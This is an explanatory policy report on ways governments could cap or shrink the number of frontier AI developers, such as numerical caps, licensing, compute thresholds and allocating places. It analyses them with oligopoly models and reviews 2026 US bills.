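# Policy levers for limiting or reducing the number of frontier AI developers

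## What a frontier developer is, how many there are, and why their number is disputed

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that performs at or near the highest level of its day, and a frontier developer is an organization that trains such models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known examples. There are few others because building one of these systems costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Governments could keep the group small or shrink it by requiring licenses, capping the number of developers, merging some of them, funding a chosen few, or making legal risks so expensive that weaker firms leave. Judging whether such a policy would work requires counting the frontier developers, and the count depends on the definition.

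### Capability, computing power and money

The simplest way to define a frontier model is to compare it with the best one available. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reserves the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones. It calls this a "moving relative benchmark". Any list of frontier developers is therefore unstable, because a developer whose models stay the same can drop off it within a few months.

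Google's rank shows how quickly the order of leading laboratories changes. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that scores models on a common set of tests, ranked Google seventh, behind, in order, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, founded by Elon Musk), and the Chinese start-ups Moonshot and Z.ai. In November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on Artificial Analysis's index by passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

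Whoever defines the frontier must also decide how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count. On the scale that Artificial Analysis used in September, the two best models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, scored 53. A margin of five points would have included those two companies and Meta. A margin of thirteen points, enough to reach a model from the Chinese group Alibaba that scored 40, would have included at least six developers, half of them Chinese. The test results give no reason to prefer either margin.

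Legislators have preferred to set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the legal thresholds as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York.

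Raising the compute threshold tenfold sharply reduces the number of developers that qualify. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI development, searched for every publicly disclosed model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found 33, from twelve developers, in data that stop at mid-2025. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had central estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The twelve developers included the Saudi oil company Aramco and the US start-up Inflection, neither of which appears in any of the 2026 lists below. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that the Center for American Progress counts as a frontier developer, had no model on Epoch's list.

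Those figures are uncertain. Where a company had disclosed too little, Epoch AI estimated training compute from test scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models passed the lower threshold, and it gave no numerical estimate for several of the 33, such as OpenAI's o3.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raises a deeper objection to using compute as a yardstick. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in a bill that California's governor vetoed later that month. Lawyers would also have to settle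 what counts as training, including whether a failed run that engineers restart counts twice and whether to count the computation that produces artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass any threshold legislators set today. A fixed threshold may therefore miss dangerous small models now and cover unremarkable large ones later.

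They propose defining the company instead of the model. In their sample wording, a covered frontier developer is one that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models, which is plausible, and that a high enough threshold would exclude small firms. But the $1 billion figure goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, the company would spend $1 billion in about ten days, though some of the money presumably pays for serving customers and not for research.

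Defining frontier developers by revenue would produce a much shorter list. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that every dedicated model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic had annualized revenue below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. That comparison leaves out Google and Meta because AI models are only one of their many businesses. A law with a revenue test would need a rule for how much of a parent company's revenue to count, and that rule could determine whether two companies or five qualify as frontier developers.

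### The count in late 2026

Epoch AI's *AI companies* database, which covers revenue, funding, staff and compute, has no formal criteria for including a company and leaves out Alibaba for lack of data.

The smallest published count is two. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post of 26 November, calls the frontier a "two-horse race" between Anthropic, with revenue running at $81 billion a year, and OpenAI, with about $70 billion. That fairly describes the business, but it is hard to defend as a count of who can build the best models, because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was so near the top of the Artificial Analysis index that month. Three is the better strict count. The Center for American Progress wrote in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a clear lead, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records new flagship models from all three within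 ten days in November. This count excludes all Chinese developers, as well as Meta, which was third in September.

Counting by computing power gives five in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware each laboratory had in use in December 2025, with Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
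|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the first two is uncertain. The table also leaves out Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts companies with fewer resources as frontier developers if they are globally competitive in capability, such as the leading Chinese laboratories, but Epoch has so far covered only American companies.

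These figures cover the computing power that developers use, whether or not they own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a government that wanted to act on computing power would have to deal with those companies first. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million worldwide. Enough hardware therefore exists for more developers, although other users are paying for it now.

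Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* has the most convenient list for China, naming six of the country's most notable AI companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. The list comes from a study of hiring, so being on it does not prove that a company's models are near the best. The September ranking does provide evidence of that for Moonshot and Z.ai.

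Adding these six to the five American laboratories gives eleven. The Center for American Progress also names Microsoft and Nvidia as developing frontier models, which brings the generous count for late 2026 to thirteen, seven of them American. That agrees with Ball and Ramakrishnan's July 2025 estimate of "five to ten firms" in the United States. The count is therefore three on a strict reading and about thirteen on a generous one, though a few other organizations might belong on either list without outsiders knowing. Newcomer's *The AI 100*, a November ranking of private AI companies, mentions Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with no public product. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) entirely on Chinese-made processors.

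### Why the count is not the market share

A count gives every developer the same weight, even though customers' spending is concentrated in a few. You and Bye put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $105 billion a year in August 2026, and cite an estimate of around $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June. The dates differ and the two companies account for sales through cloud platforms differently, so these figures don't support an exact percentage, but together the two companies clearly take the majority. If the six Chinese developers disappeared, the generous count would fall from thirteen to seven, but the industry's revenue would barely change, because China's six leading firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. If OpenAI bought Anthropic, the count would fall by only one, but a single company would receive more than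 half of the industry's revenue.

Market share also depends on whether one measures usage or revenue. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers reach many companies' models, six of the ten most used models in mid-July were Chinese, including all of the top five, according to Fortune. The Chinese models are far cheaper, so heavy use there brings in little money. A policy aimed at the number of developers may not change either kind of share, and a policy aimed at market power may not change the number of developers.

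### What people hope for and what they fear

The main argument for having fewer developers is that it would reduce the pressure to rush. A developer with many rivals close behind has a reason to cut safety testing short and release first. With fewer rivals, supporters argue, the remaining companies would also find it easier to agree on precautions. The pressure may not ease much, since two evenly matched companies can press each other as hard as ten. Supporters also expect oversight to become easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that governments have little technical expertise and that broad regulation would spread it thinly, but their own remedy is to regulate only the largest developers, which does not require anyone to leave the field. Having fewer developers could also reduce the risk of theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly,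 so that a foreign adversary steals it and builds very capable models of its own. Each additional developer is another place where this could happen, and one careless laboratory is enough. The gain would be smaller for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters without stealing anything.

Opponents mainly fear concentrated power. If fewer organizations hold the most capable systems, each can demand more of its customers, and a government has fewer companies to pressure if it wants to control them all. The Center for American Progress objects that the US president has taken control over which models reach the public, and imagines him holding back one company's model while allowing a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family has invested. Such abuse is possible with thirteen developers but would be easier with three. Opponents also expect to lose independent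 checks. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the public currently relies on the large developers themselves to find out what advanced models can do and how they might go wrong, so losing a developer also means losing a group that can contradict the others. Finally, faults would spread further. A flaw in one of a developer's models or internal processes can compromise the rest of what it builds, and if most of an economy runs on two developers' systems, one bad failure reaches half of it. All of these worries are strongest when a government merges the whole field into a single project.

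### The levers

The following sections cover whether the available levers would change the number of frontier developers, and what the downsides would be. They do not explain how racing between developers works.

An authority sets the number of developers directly when it fixes a maximum or combines companies. Every other lever changes the conditions or costs of the business, and the number then depends on who is able and willing to meet those conditions and pay those costs. The distinction is not always sharp in practice, because a licensing office that finds a reason to refuse everyone after the fourth applicant is in effect imposing a cap, even if the law doesn't call it one.

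| Lever | Acts on | How it could shrink the field | Effect on the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical cap | Permission | An authority allows a fixed maximum of developers, however many would qualify | Direct |
| License (official permission without which the activity is illegal) | Permission | Developers that cannot meet the conditions stay out or lose their license | Indirect |
| Government approval of model releases | Permission | Delay or refusal makes it harder to earn back the cost of a model | Indirect |
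| Permit above a compute threshold | Computing power | Developers without a permit must keep their training runs small | Indirect, unless the number of permits is fixed |
| Limits on exports of AI chips | Computing power | Developers in some countries cannot assemble enough hardware | Indirect |
| Merger or single national project | Ownership | Several developers become one | Direct |
| Subsidies and public contracts for national champions (firms that a state favors) | Money | Favored firms outspend the others | Indirect |
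| Liability for harm | Legal risk | The prospect of damages raises the cost of staying in | Indirect |
| Mandatory insurance | Legal risk | Firms that cannot find or afford cover have to stop | Indirect |

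## How numerical caps and entry standards set the number of developers

A cap sets a legal maximum on the number of frontier developers. An entry standard is a condition, such as passing a security audit, that any number of developers may meet, so the number that enter depends on how much they can earn and how much it costs to take part.

### The free-entry model

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published the core of this model in 1838. In the version in the lecture notes *Static Models of Oligopoly*, identical firms sell the same product at a price p = 1 − X/S, where X is their combined output and S is the size of the market. A firm that produces x therefore earns x(1 − X/S). It expands until the revenue from one more sale only offsets what it loses by lowering the price of everything else it sells, which happens when 1 − X/S − x/S = 0. With n identical firms, X equals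 nx, so each firm produces S/(n+1), the price is 1/(n+1), and each firm earns S/(n+1)².

Each firm also pays a fixed cost F every year, however much it sells. For a frontier developer, this would mainly be training runs, research staff and audits. A firm stays only if its earnings, S/(n+1)², are at least F, so new firms enter until one more would push everyone's earnings below F. The textbook chapter *Cournot Industry Performance* uses this condition. Solving for n gives the free-entry number of firms, √(S/F) − 1, rounded down.

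Take S = 100 and F = 3.5, in billions of dollars a year. The figures are only an illustration. Four firms earn 4 each, which covers F and leaves 0.5. If there were five, each would earn 2.8 and lose money. (S is larger than the industry's revenue. Four firms in this market take in 16 between them.)

| Number of firms | Each firm's earnings before fixed cost, S = 100 | The same, S = 400 |
|---|---|---|
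| 1 | 25 | 100 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 11.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

Now suppose that an entry standard costs each developer 0.05, or $50 million a year. F rises to 3.55 and there is still room for four firms. The number drops to three only when F passes 4, to two when it passes 6.25 and to one when it passes 11.1. The cost of a standard can therefore rise considerably without changing the number of firms, until a small further increase removes one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that onerous rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle". In this example, a rule that costs each developer less than $500 million a year would leave the number unchanged, though a much smaller cost would affect a start-up that is still years away from earning a full share of the market.

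If the market grows to S = 400 while F stays at 3.5, it can support nine firms. A standard that costs each firm $0.6 billion a year would limit the smaller market to three firms but allow eight in the larger one. To limit the larger market to three, F would have to exceed 16, so the standard would have to cost each firm more than $12.5 billion a year, while a numerical cap of three would work at either market size.

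This result depends on F staying constant. Only the ratio of S to F matters, so if both quadruple, the number of firms stays at four. The economist John Sutton distinguished industries where technology sets the fixed cost from industries where rivals drive it up by outspending each other on research or advertising. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested his predictions and found support for most of them: where rivals drive up the cost, markets stay more concentrated, and growth makes less room for new firms. Frontier AI looks like such an industry, so market growth may undermine an entry standard less than the jump to nine firms suggests.

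### Where frontier AI departs from the model

In the model, a firm closes as soon as it cannot cover F, but frontier developers can operate at a loss for years if investors expect profits later. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites press reports that Anthropic is preparing to raise more than $100 billion by selling shares to the public, which would pay the example's F for 28 years. A government may also fund a laboratory for military reasons or prestige without ever requiring a profit. The real number of developers can therefore exceed the free-entry number for as long as funders keep covering the losses.

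Long contracts have a similar effect. According to the same article, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. That is roughly $52 billion a year, or fifteen times the example's F, although some of the computing power presumably serves customers. A company deciding whether to quit will ignore bills it must pay either way. Suppose four-fifths of F were unavoidable in this way. Leaving would then save a firm only 0.7 of F, so all four firms would accept a compliance cost of up to 3.3 a year, instead of 0.5, before one left. A newcomer without commitments would still compare its prospects with the whole of F plus the compliance cost, so the standard would keep newcomers out at a much lower compliance cost than it would take to remove an existing firm.

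Some evidence for this comes from a very different industry. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* finds that, across 31 chemical products, more producers remained where unrecoverable costs were high relative to running costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. This pattern fits firms staying because they would recover nothing by leaving, rather than the older idea that such spending deters rivals.

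Firms are also unequal. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, telling OpenAI and Anthropic that they have a "duopoly on frontier intelligence". If he is right, a costly standard would remove the weaker firms first, however careful they were, and the number of developers could fall by half while the two leaders raced on as before. Polo's *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (2016) lists the strength of price competition, along with economies of scale and market size, among the factors that determine how many firms an industry can sustain. Developers that undercut each other earn less than the formula predicts, so fewer of them can cover F.

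### Choosing the number for a cap

A legislature could use the free-entry model to choose a cap. The lecture notes calculate the number of firms a planner would choose to maximize the product's value to customers minus fixed costs. This number, ∛(S/F) − 1, is always below the free-entry number. When S/F is 64, free entry brings seven firms and the planner would choose three. The gap arises because a new firm takes much of its business from existing firms, so its profit exceeds the value it adds. In the running example, the planner would choose two firms instead of four. After the market quadruples, the planner would choose four instead of nine, so a legal cap of two would be too low by this test.

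The test also leaves out most of the points in dispute. If firms sell different products, an additional firm adds variety, so the planner may want more entry. The planner's objective also omits the benefit of independent checks between laboratories and the harm from a catastrophe.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the danger, though from invented inputs. In his model, each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster improves a laboratory's odds of winning commercial leadership but raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out every laboratory's business. With each extra rival, a laboratory has one more competitor to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the danger it causes. The modelled probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories,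 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five.

The 75 percent figure is a judgment that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's risk levels are therefore weak evidence, but the differences between them are more informative. Going from five laboratories to four does not lower the risk, because four already push research to the highest level the model allows, while going from three to two lowers it by 22 percentage points. On that reasoning, a cap would have to be very tight to be worth having, and two laboratories would still run a risk above 50 percent.

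In the same model, a safety standard can reduce risk almost as much as removing a laboratory. If a rule made each of three laboratories devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, they would respond by racing harder, but the risk would still fall to about 54 percent. Limiting the speed of all three would reduce the risk to 6 percent, or to 47 percent if the limit could delay them by at most a year.

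Governments have written numbers into law for cellular carriers and for makers of some controlled drugs, but no published AI proposal appears to name a number greater than one. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, covers "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers", but that phrase describes who must comply, and another company could join them. A plan for a slower international path to superintelligence, which Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed in July, would have "multiple companies across multiple countries" proceed with care but gives no figure. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) uses "number of licenses" to mean how many a single developer might need at successive stages of its work. The campaign group ControlAI wants three tiers of license, which would allow any developer that meets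 the safety requirements to proceed.

Some literature does address a limit of one developer. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the research group Forethought guessed, with much uncertainty, that centralizing would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. The lack of proposals for a limit of two, three or five is understandable, because anyone who proposed one would have to explain why one more developer would be too many. Even Gan uses three laboratories only as an assumption.

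### Allocating the places

When a cap is lower than the number of developers willing to enter, a place under it is worth money. With a cap of three in the original market, each developer earns $6.25 billion a year, pays $3.5 billion in costs and keeps $2.75 billion, compared with $0.5 billion for each of the four firms under free entry. Who receives the profit from a place depends on how the places are allocated.

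If the government auctions the places, it collects much of their value, and officials don't have to judge who deserves one. But the highest bidder is the developer that expects the most profit, which may be the one that plans to move fastest. Existing holders can also gain by buying a place and leaving it empty. Suppose two developers hold places and a third place comes up for sale. An outsider would earn 2.75 a year from it. Each holder would earn 7.6 a year if the place stayed empty but only 2.75 if the outsider used it. Either holder would therefore lose almost 4.9 a year if the outsider won, so it would outbid the outsider. An auction therefore needs rules against owning two places and against leaving a place idle.

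A lottery is quick and leaves no room for favoritism, but it gives a careless applicant the same chance as a careful one. It would also attract people who only want to resell their place. If winners can resell, the places end up with the developers that would have won an auction anyway, and the lottery winners keep the money. An authority could restrict the draw to developers that have already passed a safety and security test, but it would then need an entry standard as well as a cap.

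In comparative selection, officials score applicants on criteria such as security, safety record and financial strength, and choose the best. It is the only method that picks developers for the qualities that motivated the cap. It is also slow, and because a place is worth billions, each applicant has reason to spend heavily on persuading the officials. The Center for American Progress's worry about presidential favoritism is especially relevant here, because scores for "safety culture" are easy to manipulate and hard to check.

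The scores might not be stable either. If the United States had capped the number of developers at four and filled the places by the September 2026 test rankings, Google would have been excluded, even though it had a model near the top again by November.

Grandfathering gives the places to developers already in the field when the rule starts. It meets the least resistance from powerful companies, and no one has to close if the cap equals the present number. But the holders get the full value of their places for free. A long gap between the announcement and the starting date would also give every developer near the cut-off a new reason to rush out a more capable model before the list closed. An authority could reduce this rush by using a past date to determine who qualifies.

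### Transfer, expiry and failed holders

If holders may sell their places, a developer that could make better use of one can buy it without waiting for an official. But an existing holder might buy a place to remove a competitor. In the original market with a cap of four, if one of the four developers buys another and shuts it down, only three remain, although the cap still allows four. The buyer's profit rises from 0.5 to 2.75, so it could pay up to 2.25 a year for a place that earns its owner 0.5.

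*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* gives another reason to question free trading of places. It shows that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not close substitutes. Places for AI developers are not close substitutes, because the public cares whether a place goes to a laboratory with strong security or one that loses its secrets. A regulator would therefore want to approve each buyer.

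Fixed terms let the authority reconsider how many developers to allow and which ones. ARI's blueprint, which sets a standard, would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and a cap could have a similar expiry date. But a short term conflicts with ten-year computing contracts. A developer that still owed billions after its place expired would press hard for renewal, and an official might reasonably hesitate to refuse. A long term protects investment but keeps in place a number that nobody could have chosen well at the start.

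A holder may also go bankrupt or break the rules badly enough to lose its place. Unless another company can take over, the number of developers then falls below the cap. Reopening the competition would take time, and a newcomer would need computing power, staff and several training runs to match the remaining holders. In the example, a fall from three holders to two raises the price by a third. Knowing this, an authority may be slow to punish any holder, which would weaken the rules for all of them. It could keep a list of qualified reserves, or require a failed developer to sell its models and equipment to an approved buyer that doesn't already hold a place.

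### Comparing caps with standards

A numerical cap makes the maximum number of developers predictable, provided that the law clearly defines who counts as one. An entry standard makes developers' obligations predictable but does not fix how many there will be, and neither policy guarantees a minimum number.

When the right number is unknown, the usual starting point is a 1974 paper on regulation in general, *Prices vs. Quantities*, by the economist Martin Weitzman. It compares ordering a quantity with setting a price and letting producers respond. The two give the same result if the planner knows all costs and benefits, but otherwise they go wrong in different ways. In Weitzman's example, a rescue needs a certain number of flights. A planner who only announces a payment per flight may get too few planes, which is a disaster, or too many, which is a waste.

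His result for the advantage of prices over quantities is

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Here σ² measures the planner's error about the cost of one more unit, C″ is how quickly that cost rises, and B″ is how quickly the benefit of one more unit changes. Weitzman takes B″ to be negative, because each extra unit usually brings less benefit than the last. A planner should then fix the quantity if benefits curve more sharply than costs and set a price if they don't. Error about the benefits doesn't affect the choice as long as it is unrelated to error about the costs.

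Weitzman's paper concerns amounts of output, so applying it to a number of companies is an analogy. The "output" here is the reduction in the number of developers. An entry standard corresponds to the price, since it raises the cost of being a developer, and a cap corresponds to the quantity. On Gan's figures, removing the fifth laboratory does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, removing the fourth reduces it by 6 points, and removing the third by 22. Each removal brings more benefit than the last, so B″ is positive and both parts of the formula favor the standard. The risk is 75 percent with exactly three laboratories, but averages 67 percent with an even chance of two or four. In the running example, the same uncertainty costs customers about $1 billion a year in lost value, which is small compared with an 8-point reduction in catastrophe risk.

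That calculation deserves little weight, given where Gan's figures come from. But it shows that the case for a cap depends on danger jumping once the field passes some particular number of developers, and nobody has shown that such a number exists. A cap of three would be very useful, for instance, if a pact among developers could hold with three members but would collapse with four.

Research on fisheries gives another reason for caution about fixed numbers. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) cite a later result of Weitzman's that, when biologists cannot predict how fish stocks will breed, a tax on the catch can leave the intended number of fish in the sea, while a quota is not guaranteed to do so. A legislature that sets a number of developers without knowing how large the AI market will become faces a somewhat similar problem. Weitzman (2019) concludes in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*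 that countries acting separately can each use the 1974 rule, but only if their uncertainties are independent. Independence is doubtful for the United States and China because their developers use similar methods.

Caps leave the remaining firms with much more profit than entry standards do. The formula in *Cournot Industry Performance* implies that four firms under free entry would together earn less than a fifth of a monopolist's profit. Under a cap of three in the larger market of 400, each firm would earn a profit of $21.5 billion a year and charge two and a half times the price that nine competitors would. A standard strict enough to leave three firms would consume most of that profit, because each firm would spend at least $16 billion on fixed costs. Whether the standard is better than the cap depends on whether that spending improves safety.

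Large profits attract lobbying, so developers admitted under a cap would lobby to keep it low and excluded developers would lobby to raise it. Everyone could see whether the number rose or fell. Lobbying over a standard is harder to follow because it concerns what counts as an adequate audit or when a company must pass one. Weitzman makes a related point in a footnote. When an executive agency sets the price and the legislature sets the quantity, the agency can adjust more easily but may also give in more easily to special interests.

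Caps are more vulnerable to legal challenge than entry standards. A developer that passes every test but is refused because three others came earlier can argue that nothing in its own conduct explains the decision, while one that fails a security test can only dispute the test. Legislators could reduce this risk by putting both the number and the method of allocation in the statute instead of leaving them to an agency. If the companies tried to settle the number among themselves, antitrust law would apply. Gan notes that US Department of Justice guidance judges qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by a rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, and he distinguishes safety standards from agreements on prices or output. An agreement about which rivals may operate would be much harder to defend than a shared safety test.

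A government can also combine a cap with an entry fee. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (1997), a study of climate policy, found that a strict emissions limit did much better when firms could buy extra permits at a high fixed price. The equivalent for AI would be a cap of three developers, with any other qualified developer allowed to enter for a fee of, say, $10 billion a year. In the market of 100, a fourth developer would have only 0.5 left after its other fixed costs, so the cap would hold. In the market of 400, it would have 12.5 left and could afford the fee. A fifth would have 7.6 left, less than the fee, and would stay out.

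## Licensing proposals for frontier developers

A license is the strictest kind of entry standard, because officials can refuse or revoke it. In 2023 several prominent people, including the head of OpenAI, supported licensing frontier AI developers. Most of the bills and drafts circulated in the US Congress in 2026 are milder. They would require developers to register, publish reports and hire auditors, but would seldom let officials refuse permission.

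### How a license would work

Suppose a country requires a license for any training run above 10^26 operations, and a start-up plans a run three times that size. Before training begins, the start-up estimates the computation and applies for a license. In the application, it names its owners and the data center it will use, describes its security and lists the tests it intends to run.

Before the model exists, officials can judge only the company. Smith suggests checking whether it has secure facilities and hardware, controls on access to the model's parameters, a program against insider threats, and plans to evaluate the model at regular intervals during training. Once the model exists, officials can also ask for evidence that it behaves safely. Smith concedes that the science of evaluation is at an early stage and that even leading developers discover new capabilities after release. A licensing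 office would therefore often decide on weak evidence, and its decisions would depend heavily on whether it tends to approve or refuse applications when in doubt.

Legislators can decide in advance whether the developer must prove that its model is safe enough or officials must prove that it is dangerous. They can also decide what happens when the licensing office misses its deadline. Automatic refusal would make a backlog of applications work like an unannounced cap, while automatic approval would weaken the license as the office fell behind.

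A license normally comes with conditions. Smith would require developers to monitor a released model's inputs and outputs and report dangerous behavior. Inspectors check compliance, and a breach can lead to a fine, a suspension or the loss of the license. The developer can challenge these penalties in court. For a small company, the most important detail may be whether a suspension stays in force during the appeal. Frontier models go out of date within months, and a company with one model and no other income could run out of money before winning its case.

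### Training, deployment and hardware

Governments could require a license to train a model, to release it, or to run the data center used for training. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

A training license lets officials stop a project before the developer has spent most of the money. It also covers dangers that arise before release, such as a foreign government stealing the model from a poorly secured data center. But officials can judge only the company at this stage, which puts newcomers without a track record at a disadvantage.

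A deployment license lets regulators judge an actual model, but a refusal comes after the developer has paid for training. A company with several models can absorb that loss and try again. A start-up that raised enough for a single large run probably cannot, and investors would consider this before funding it. A deployment license alone would also leave a company free to use a refused model internally.

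A hardware license applies to whoever operates the computers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so they might not need one. Regulators would have fewer applicants to review, and data centers are easier to inspect than software. However, Google rents computing power to other laboratories while competing with them. If only a few companies held hardware licenses, a newcomer might have to rent from a rival.

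### The 2023 debate

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. Nine days later, Microsoft published *Governing AI*, a blueprint that supported licensing highly capable models and the data centers that run them. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement, which could include licensing.

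That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, released a legislative framework that included a license for advanced models. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, came closest to a statute with its April 2024 draft, which sorted AI systems into levels of concern and would have required permits from a new federal agency for the riskiest. None of these proposals limited the number of license holders.

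Licensing then lost ground. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that resemble what companies already do had become law. The modest ones include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. At the federal level, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, relied on public disclosure and independent verification instead of government approval before release, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

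### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

Hawley and Blumenthal had dropped the license by the time they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate that September. The bill covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of company size. These developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. A developer that refused could not release its system, even as an open-weight model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

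Under the bill, a developer whose model did badly in every test would receive a formal report on the risks but could still release the model. The bill sets no deadline for the tests, and it is unclear whether a developer would have to wait for the results. It mentions licensing only as one of the subjects on which the Secretary of Energy must send Congress recommendations within 360 days. The program must also prepare options for dealing with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, including "potential nationalization". The bill could lead to licensing, or even to a single national developer, but only if Congress passed a second law. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

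### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The bill's financial tests cover the previous 36 months and combine the developer's figures with those of its affiliates.

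| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; register yearly and pay a fee |
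| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain a government-licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

The revenue test counts the whole corporate group, so Google and Meta pass it easily, and OpenAI and Anthropic pass it on their own sales. But a company must meet both the revenue and research spending tests to move up a tier, so Safe Superintelligence, which has no public product, could spend $10 billion on research and stay in the lowest tier for lack of revenue. Officials could raise the thresholds later but not lower them.

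One provision resembles a license in that it bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. However, the statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the bill gives officials no ground for rejecting a complete one. The penalty for not having a statement on file is $10,000 a day, a negligible amount for a company of that size.

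The bill creates true licenses only for the assessors. The Commerce Department would issue these licenses, check the assessors' independence from the industry, and revoke the licenses of those that did poor work. An assessor judges whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer must respond in writing to any corrections the assessor recommends, but a bad report does not by itself take away the developer's right to operate.

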